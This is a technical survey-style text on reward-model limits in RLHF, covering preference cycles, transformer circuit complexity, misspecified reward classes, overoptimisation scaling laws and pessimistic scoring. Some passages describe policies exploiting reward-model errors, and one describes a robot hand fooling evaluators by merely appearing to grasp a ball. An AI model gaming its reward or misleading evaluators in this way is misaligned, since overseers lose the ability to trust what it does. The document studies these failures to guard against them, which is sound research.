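Such a cycle can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, another third y₂, y₃, y₁, and the rest y₃, y₁, y₂. Two thirds then prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

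To predict a preference of 2/3, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score difference of ln 2. Going round the cycle, the three differences would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But

[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] + [r(y₂) − r(y₃)] + [r(y₃) − r(y₁)] = 0

for any scores at all. The argument does not depend on how the model computes r, so extra layers cannot help, whether in the head or in the transformer.

The best the model can do is give all three responses the same score, which predicts ½ for every pair. The loss for a pair of different responses then exceeds the minimum by

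KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2) = ⅔ ln(4/3) + ⅓ ln(2/3) ≈ 0.0566.

Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so six of the nine possible pairs contain different responses, and the average excess is 0.0566 · 6/9 ≈ 0.0378.

If the head receives both features, it can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. The agreement cost is 0.0378. If the head receives only the first feature, it cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃. Their probabilities of winning against y₂, 2/3 and 1/3, average to ½, so p_φ is ½ for every pair. Equal scores match p_φ exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.0378.

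The finer features therefore move the loss from one term to the other without reducing it. They would help if the preferences were consistent. For example, if we change the last preference so that 4/5 of annotators prefer y₁ to y₃, the scores 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0 fit all three comparisons exactly. The table gives the excess loss with the best possible head in each case.

| Preferences | Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
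|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | first only | 0.0378 | 0 | 0.0378 |
| Cycle | both | 0 | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |
| Consistent | first only | 0.0680 | 0 | 0.0680 |
| Consistent | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For larger sets of responses, Dong and colleagues use triples to bound the agreement cost from below. Let C be the sum of the log-odds ln(p_φ/(1 − p_φ)) around a triple, and κ the smallest value of p_φ(1 − p_φ) among its three pairs. If the scores predict no pair more confidently than p_φ does, the agreement cost is at least 1/18 of the average of κC². In the example, this bound is 0.0119, about a third of the true agreement cost.

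### Jokes, sushi and dialogues

Dong and colleagues used three datasets to test whether real preferences behave like this. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains their rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of multi-turn dialogues with language models. The features came from pretrained text encoders, two on Jester and Sushi and one on MT-Bench, and the number of dimensions varied. For each group of responses with the same features, they fitted one free score by gradient descent, so the form of the head imposed no limit.

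In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Dong and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing values, and conclude that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset.

Cycles explain why richer features may stop helping, as in the example, but not why the total rises. If richer features keep all the distinctions the coarser ones made, a head can ignore the new distinctions and reproduce the old scores, so the lowest achievable loss on a given set of preferences cannot rise. Dong and colleagues' synthetic features are nested in this way, so an increase there must come from the fitting, for example from gradient descent that stops before it reaches the best scores. With few comparisons, a rich model might also overfit and do worse on new data.

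Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of updates, each fitting the reward and then shifting the responses towards those with high scores. The total excess loss grew over the rounds. Their update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), with β > 0, so the policy stops changing only when all remaining responses have the same score. This result may not carry over to standard RLHF, which penalises distance from a reference policy and so lets the policy converge while scores still differ.

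The decomposition also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy implicitly scores a response by a multiple of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). This is one number per response, so DPO cannot fit a preference cycle either.

### Models that compare pairs

A model can represent a cycle of preferences if it scores pairs of responses. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the usual Bradley–Terry score. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of responses, because the model computes a short vector for each response and combines the vectors.

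For the three-response example, it is enough to represent each response y by a point (a, b) in the plane. Let the score of y over y′ be ab′ − ba′, where (a′, b′) is the point for y′. This score changes sign when the two responses swap places. If the three points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.895 centered at the origin, each response's score over the next is 0.895² · sin 120° ≈ 0.693 ≈ ln 2, so all three predicted probabilities are 2/3.

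A perfect fit does not determine which response a policy should give, because every response loses to another. If a policy picks each response with probability 1/3, no other policy beats it more than half the time, and it is the only policy with this property. Another option is to train a separate scalar reward for each group of annotators. Each group in the example has a consistent ranking, so the cycle disappears, but the designer then has to decide how to combine the groups' rewards.

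### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Even when preferences are consistent, the head can represent them only if the features contain the necessary information. Suppose a prompt lists n instructions, each rearranging five parcels among the delivery robot's five compartments, and the response states where every parcel ends up. The reward is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

If the response also lists the arrangement after every instruction, the reward model can easily check it in parallel. The model checks that each instruction turns the previous arrangement into the next one, and then that all these checks passed. A long derivation is easy to check in the same way if it writes out every step and names the earlier lines each step uses. When the response gives only the final arrangement, the reward model has to combine all n instructions itself.

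Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates. They assume that the transformer stores at most c·log₂ n bits at each of its n tokens, for some constant c. The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit piece by piece:

1. A function of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs. A circuit of depth 3 can compare the actual input with all of them at once and look up the answer.
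2. An attention weight depends on the contents of two tokens, so a look-up of this kind can compute it. Further look-ups multiply the contents by the normalised weights and compute the layer's output at each token.
3. Attention also adds up values from all n tokens, once to normalise the weights and once to combine the contents. Circuits with majority gates can do each sum in a fixed depth D.

Each transformer layer needs three look-ups of depth 3 and two sums of depth D, for a circuit depth of 9 + 2D. With another look-up for the input, a transformer with d layers has a circuit depth of 3 + (9 + 2D)d, however long the input is. A score head with a fixed number of layers adds a fixed depth, so the whole reward model stays in TC⁰.

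One program with very little memory must also be able to generate the circuits for all input lengths. This condition, called uniformity, rules out circuits whose design encodes the answer to an unsolvable problem.

What a transformer can compute depends on the precision assumed. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers using a constant number of bits are confined to the smaller class AC⁰, because with so few bits a token cannot attend equally to every position as the input grows. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to much higher precision than anyone would use in practice. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied on assumptions such as unlimited precision.

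Researchers widely conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain the parcel problem, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem also concerns growing inputs, so it does not rule out correct answers at any fixed length. The constants in the proof are enormous. A token with 4,096 features of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a look-up table covering every possible value of the token would need 2^65,536 entries. A practical transformer may therefore handle long lists of instructions before the limit takes effect.

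### Extra layers and written steps

The parcel problem needs fewer serial steps than the list of instructions suggests. A model can combine instructions 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, instructions 3 and 4 into another, and so on, which halves the list. For 1,024 instructions, ten rounds are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a transformer with

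4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up. Other constructions might reach further with the same number of layers.

They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the best runs closely followed

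layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

so 24 layers reached about 310 rearrangements. Extra width helped much less. At 6 layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements, and a width of 1,024 reached about 30. If that trend continued, matching the 24-layer network would take a width in the hundreds of trillions.

These networks were trained on labels that gave the correct arrangement after every instruction. A reward model would lack this advantage, because a comparison between two responses records only which one is better.

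Even this kind of depth is probably not enough for some problems. Suppose the prompt contains a list of if–then rules such as "if A and B, then C", and the reward depends on whether a conclusion follows from them. When the response contains no derivation, the reward model has to determine this itself, which is a P-complete problem. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that repeating a block of transformer layers r times gives no more power than circuits with depth proportional to r. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P cannot be solved by any polynomial-size circuits whose depth is a fixed power of log n. If so, repeating the block a number of times that grows as a fixed power of log n is not enough to solve the if–then problem.

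A model can also gain serial steps by writing out intermediate results, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. For the parcels, it can write down the arrangement after each instruction, and then it needs only the latest arrangement and the next instruction to continue. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute.

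Letting the model write only O(log n) tokens adds little, because the number of possible texts is then a power of n, and a circuit can test all of them in parallel to find the one the transformer would write. The table summarises what transformers with O(log n) bits of precision can do. The negative entries depend on the conjecture that the parcel problem lies outside TC⁰.

| Layers | Written tokens | What the model can compute | Parcel problem |
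|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | none | problems in TC⁰ | no |
| fixed, with width a power of n | none | problems in TC⁰ | no |
| on the order of log n | none | some problems believed to lie outside TC⁰ | yes |
| fixed | on the order of log n | problems in TC⁰ | no |
| fixed | on the order of n | at most what a computer can do in time n² | yes |
| fixed | a power of n | all of P | yes |

The results in the last two rows depend partly on idealised attention, in which a token attends equally to all the tokens that match best and ignores the rest. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also cautions that a transformer that can use intermediate steps may not learn to use them well.

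### Reward models that reason before scoring

Several groups have built reward models that generate text before judging a response. *RM-R1* (2025) distinguishes scalar models, which output a score directly, from generative models, which write a judgement, and from reasoning models, which developers often train to work through an evaluation before giving a verdict. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) introduces a hybrid called LatentRM, in which one component writes a rationale and a scalar model uses it to score the response. Both are trained on a single objective, so the first component can learn to write rationales that help the scalar model.

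*Think Twice* (2025) compares such designs on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, three benchmarks that test how reliably a model prefers the better response. The scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored highest on RewardBench, at 95.1, but averaged 78.8 over the three because it scored only 70.9 on RM-Bench and 70.5 on RMB, where models focused on reasoning did better. Generative models that wrote a critique first did not consistently beat the scalar ones. JudgeLRM-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 64.3, below even the weaker scalar models. The paper reports that its own models, which reason in two turns, performed well on all three benchmarks.

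A reasoning model can therefore do better or worse than a scalar one, but comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the written steps. INF-ORM has about ten times as many parameters as JudgeLRM-7B, and the models also differ in their starting point and training. Developers typically use the Bradley–Terry loss to fit scalar models to pairwise comparisons, while they often train reasoning models on written critiques or worked solutions. Those texts contain information, missing from a bare comparison, about why a response is wrong. A model might learn better features from them even if it wrote nothing when scoring.

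*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) ran a more controlled test, varying how many tokens a trained model could write before its verdict. On RewardBench, higher limits consistently improved accuracy for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Within each size, the weights and training data stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. But cutting off a model that learned to finish its reasoning may hurt it for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and longer reasoning also uses more computation.

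Meaningless filler tokens would be a useful control. They give a transformer more room for parallel computation, but a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of them stays in TC⁰. If written reasoning beat the same number of filler tokens, with the same base model and training comparisons, extra parallel computation could not explain the difference. The parcel problem would be a good test because its difficulty grows with the number of instructions and the correct answer is always known.

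Some of the advantage may also come from the form of the output. A judge that compares two responses directly can reproduce cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no scalar model can fit. A hybrid that scores each response separately with a single number cannot reproduce them, however much reasoning it generates before the score.

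## What happens when the objective lies outside the model class

If no setting of a reward model's weights gives the true reward, training at best finds the function the model can compute that is closest to it on average over the training data. But a policy trained on the learned reward moves away from those data, towards whatever scores highest.

### Average error and error after optimisation

Suppose a reward model is right about 99.9 per cent of a policy's outputs and rates the other 0.1 per cent, which are bad, above all the rest. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. It returns a bad output whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

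1 − 0.999^N.

This is about 9.5 per cent for N = 100, 63 per cent for N = 1,000 and 99.995 per cent for N = 10,000.

Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as before, because the output has to be among the N draws. The average size of the reward model's error can therefore grow at most N-fold, so a small average error stays small as long as N is much smaller than the inverse of that error. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since enough training can move a policy almost entirely onto outputs that were once rare.

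### When the reward class or the policy class is too small

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare two ways of learning from comparisons. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model and then looks for the policy that maximises

V(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

DPO fits the policy's implicit scores, β ln(π/π_ref), directly to the comparisons. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the result depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward r* and whether the policy class contains the best policy π*.

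| | r* in the reward class | r* outside the reward class |
|---|---|---|
| π* in the policy class | both methods find π* | DPO finds π*; RLHF may do worse |
| π* outside the policy class | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse | either may do better |

If neither the reward class nor the policy class contains its target, but the reward class and the policy's implicit scores cover the same functions up to constants, RLHF and DPO do equally well. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's outputs, can beat both in this case.

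When only the policy class is too small, unlimited comparisons determine r* up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant does not affect which policy maximises V. The second stage of RLHF therefore maximises the true V over all available policies. DPO also returns one of these policies, so it cannot achieve a higher V.

An example with one prompt and β = 1 shows how it can do worse. The prompt has three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −5. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 49.95 per cent each and the third 0.1 per cent. The policy class contains only two policies, A and B.

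| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit scores of the three responses | 0, 0, −5 | 1, 0, 5 |
| Excess loss on comparisons | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| Probability of the third response | below 0.001% | 7.4% |
| V | 0.50 | −0.04 |

DPO selects B, which gets the common comparison right and is badly wrong only about a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces. RLHF selects A because it evaluates each policy on that policy's own outputs. Comparisons between B's outputs would reveal the mistake here, but Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can also do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling rule designed to bring its objective close to V.

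A reward class that is too small is a realistic worry, since OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has the harder target. A reward model scores finished responses, while a policy must account, at each token it writes, for the rewards of all possible continuations.

They also find an advantage for RLHF when data are limited and both model classes contain their targets. In a task with two-token responses, where only k of the d weights on the first token's features matter, the squared error of reward learning shrinks like k log d / n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. Achieving the faster rate requires searching for the best set of k weights, which generally takes a lot of computation. The computationally efficient alternative only guarantees an error of order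 √(k log d / n), which is worse than d/n in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies. The gain may also be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4 to 8 per cent of the weights matter in a real reward model, which makes k log d only about 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d when d = 4,096.

Experiments with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, agreed with the table. Another trained model served as the true reward. Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its linear head and last block. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened, and worse when the reward model was. But the strong reward model was the true reward, while the weak one was trained on a finite set of comparisons, so its errors may come from limited data as well as from the frozen layers.

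### Objectives that leave something out

A reward model may also ignore something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which such an omission causes unlimited harm:

- True utility is continuous and strictly increases in each of L attributes of the world.
- The attributes compete for a limited resource, so that raising one eventually requires lowering another.
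- The proxy objective strictly increases in some attributes and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser pushes the proxy towards its highest achievable value.
- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.

Under these conditions, utility ends up at or below any chosen level u if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Among the feasible states with utility at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources for an attribute that the proxy counts, so another feasible state has a higher proxy score. That second state's utility must be below u, so an optimiser that keeps improving the proxy eventually pushes utility below u.

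Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7) and cannot fall below zero, and the proxy counts only the first two. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, utility rises from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Early improvement is therefore no evidence that further optimisation is safe. The floor at zero limits the loss in this example.

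The argument still works for the worst-margin objective, even though that objective does not strictly increase in every margin (improving a margin that is not the worst leaves the score unchanged). Suppose the delivery robot's three margins can total at most 3, none can fall below −10, and the proxy is the smaller of the first two. Maximizing the proxy gives margins of (6.5, 6.5, −10), with a proxy score of 6.5 and a true score of −10, whereas (1, 1, 1) would have had a true score of 1.

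The theorem's premises need to be checked before it is applied, because they do not always hold. Omitted attributes might not compete with those in the proxy. For example, driving more slowly can improve both the robot's distance from people and its braking margin. There is also no harm if utility is the plain sum of two attributes and the resource limit applies to that same sum, because every unit lost in one is a unit gained in the other. There may also be a limit that keeps an omitted attribute from getting very bad.

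The premise a designer can most easily control is unlimited optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the optimiser's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

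Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. If the system keeps all omitted attributes constant and the proxy matches true utility under that restriction, raising the proxy also raises true utility, but this requires control over attributes that people may not have listed. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

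### Reward-model size and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when raising the learned score further lowers the true one. To measure it, researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the truth, train smaller proxies on its judgements, and optimise against the proxies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the gold score under best-of-N sampling follows

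d(a − b·d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The score peaks at a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the peak. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy can make an informed choice among only about 2pM of them, and the best of m normal draws is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A divergence of at most K limits the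 gain separately, so that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

They tested how the gold score depends on M, the number of training comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they sampled N responses to each of 128 prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score over all values of N. When the labels contained no noise, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in this score. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well. Over the tested range, M grows 500-fold but √(ln M) grows by only 40 per cent, so adding data of the same kind improves the score only slowly.

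A designer also cannot see the peak, because finding the best N required the gold scores. The theory does not restrict what the proxy can represent. It describes the limit set by the data, and a model class that is too small adds further errors.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) measured how the size of a reward model affects the policy it trains for creative writing. Each reward model is a judge that reads two stories and names the better one. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained policies through online DPO, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. The following ratings are for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with judges that answered directly, and each is an average over the run's five best checkpoints.

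| Judge size (parameters) | Gold rating of the policy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 1630 |

The gain from increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters means the better policy would win about 72 per cent of comparisons. So judges larger than the policy still helped, though among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

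A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted its usefulness in training. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than direct judges did, but direct judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge's checkpoint with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3 per cent.

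The gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may favor the same outputs as the direct judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of outputs, and it chose those from direct judges in 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

### Too little capacity or too little data

A larger reward model helps only if the smaller one lacked capacity. Let L be the expected loss on new comparisons, r̂ the fitted reward and r_F the best function in the model class. Then

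L(r̂) − L(r*) = [L(r_F) − L(r*)] + [L(r̂) − L(r_F)].

The difference between r_F and r* comes from limited capacity, so collecting more data does not remove it. The difference between r̂ and r_F comes from limited data or imperfect training.

Suppose two safety margins are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the model is a weighted sum plus a constant, fitted to exact scores. With unlimited data, the best fit to min(x₁, x₂) is

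½x₁ + ½x₂ − ⅓.

Suppose an outcome has to meet two requirements, and its true score is the smaller of the two margins by which it meets them, where a negative margin means a violation. If the margins are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the best linear reward model is their average minus 1/3. Its mean squared error is 1/18, a quarter of the variance of the true score. The model ranks (1, −0.2), which violates a requirement, above (0.3, 0.3), which meets both, with scores of about 0.07 and −0.03. More training examples cannot correct this because no linear model can represent the minimum of two margins, but a network with one hidden layer of three ReLUs can represent it exactly.

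An experimenter can tell limited capacity from limited data by using a known gold reward, varying model size and the number of comparisons independently, and tracking the held-out loss for each size as the data grow. If the loss levels off above the gold reward's loss and a larger model levels off lower, capacity is the likely limit. If the loss keeps falling with more data and models of different sizes perform alike, data are the limit. High loss on the training comparisons also points to capacity, unless the labels are noisy or cyclic. A small model's loss may also level off because training failed to find better weights, and trying other starting weights or distillation may reveal this.

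Aouad and colleagues' data come close to this design. Even the smallest proxy kept improving along √(ln M) up to 300,000 comparisons, which suggests it was still short of data. *SoliReward* (2025) varies only model size, so its diagnosis is more tentative. It compares video reward models with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion, and the 14-billion model's margins between good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes the smallest model's errors to capacity and the largest model's to lack of data. Training the 14-billion model on more videos would test the second claim.

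A designer without a gold reward can check whether the model class is too small by fitting it to data from different sources. If the class contains r*, enough comparisons from any sufficiently varied set of outputs lead to r*. Otherwise the best fit depends on the set. For example, when r* is min(x₁, x₂), a weighted sum fitted to outcomes with x₁ < x₂ becomes x₁, and one fitted to outcomes with x₁ > x₂ becomes x₂. So if two large datasets that each cover the features well produce clearly different rewards, the class is probably too small.

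Retraining a misspecified reward model on the current policy's outputs can make it more accurate on those outputs but less accurate on others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining with fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

How well the KL penalty in V protects against an imperfect reward depends on how badly the reward model is wrong. In the example with 0.1 per cent bad outputs, suppose the model scores these Δ higher than all the others, which it scores equally. The policy that maximises the learned score minus the penalty then produces a bad output with probability

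0.001·e^(Δ/β) / (0.999 + 0.001·e^(Δ/β)).

The share of bad outputs is 2 per cent when Δ is 3β and 96 per cent when Δ is 10β. A fixed limit on the divergence is safer because it holds whatever the scores are, but it must be tight. A limit of 1 already allows 22 per cent of outputs to be bad, and a limit of ln 1,000, about 6.9, allows all of them to be bad.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence limit grow like ln(pM). Once pM exceeds 1,000, such a limit lets the policy put all its probability on the bad outputs. The advice suits errors caused by missing data, but it doesn't protect against a rare error that persists because the model class is too small.

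A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 across one set of runs, the peak gold rating rose from about 380 to 1122. The smallest value did best, so the optimum may be lower still, and longer training might change the result. The penalty restrains improvements as well as exploitation because it depends on how unusual an output is under the reference policy, not on whether the reward model is wrong about it.

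### Pessimistic scoring

Pessimistic methods lower the scores of outputs about which the reward model is uncertain. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then rank responses by

r̂(x, y) − λ · (prediction error),

on the assumption that the error is large for unusual responses. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, they chose the best of 512 answers and measured the share that were correct. The predictor had trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

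| Test set | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical responses. On the two unfamiliar test sets, the system did better without the reward model. The method cannot catch the reward model's errors on typical responses, and Yu and colleagues prove an advantage only in a simplified linear setting.

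Another option is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that policies still exploit a misleading feature when all the models rely on it. This problem is worse when the model class is too small. In the two-margin example, every weighted sum fitted to enough data approaches ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ⅓, so the models come to agree but still share the same error.

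Ono and colleagues need only one reward model. For each response, they calculate how far the weights of the linear head would have to move before the response's score crossed the average score of its group. This distance is

Δⱼ = |score − group average| / ‖features − average features‖.

Training gives less weight to responses with a small Δⱼ. For example, a response that scores 0.5 above average has Δⱼ = 0.5 if its features are at distance 1 from the average, but Δⱼ = 0.1 if they are at distance 5. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, the method beat the alternatives on gold win rate in most settings. But it accounts only for changes to the head, so it cannot detect errors that come from the features.

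### Detecting that no reward in the class fits

Ordinary Bayesian uncertainty does not reveal that a model class is too small. A learner might start with only two candidate rewards and consider them equally likely. If the observed feedback has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under one and 10⁻⁹ under the other, the learner becomes 99.9 per cent confident in the first, although both explain the feedback badly.

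In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well its candidate rewards explain what the person does. If a correction looks sensible under some candidate, the robot learns from it as usual. If it looks nearly random under all of them, the robot's confidence drops and it changes its objective less. They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using demonstrated movements and physical corrections.

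A similar check works for reward models trained on comparisons if several people judge each pair. The spread of their answers shows how much of the loss comes from disagreement between people. If the model's loss on new comparisons is well above that amount and does not fall with more data, the model class may be too small. Without repeated judgements, a poor fit could equally mean that people answered inconsistently.

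The check works only where feedback exists. A reward model can fit its training comparisons without having learned the objective, so the check requires new comparisons, preferably between outputs of the optimised policy.

Even a reward model that fits human feedback perfectly may be misleading if people misjudge what they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. A reward for appearing to grasp the ball explains their feedback better than the reward they had in mind, so a test of fit would favour the wrong objective. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe happened and treating their approval as a response to that belief. They show that such a model need not be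 exact, but their work is theoretical and leaves open how to build one for real evaluators.
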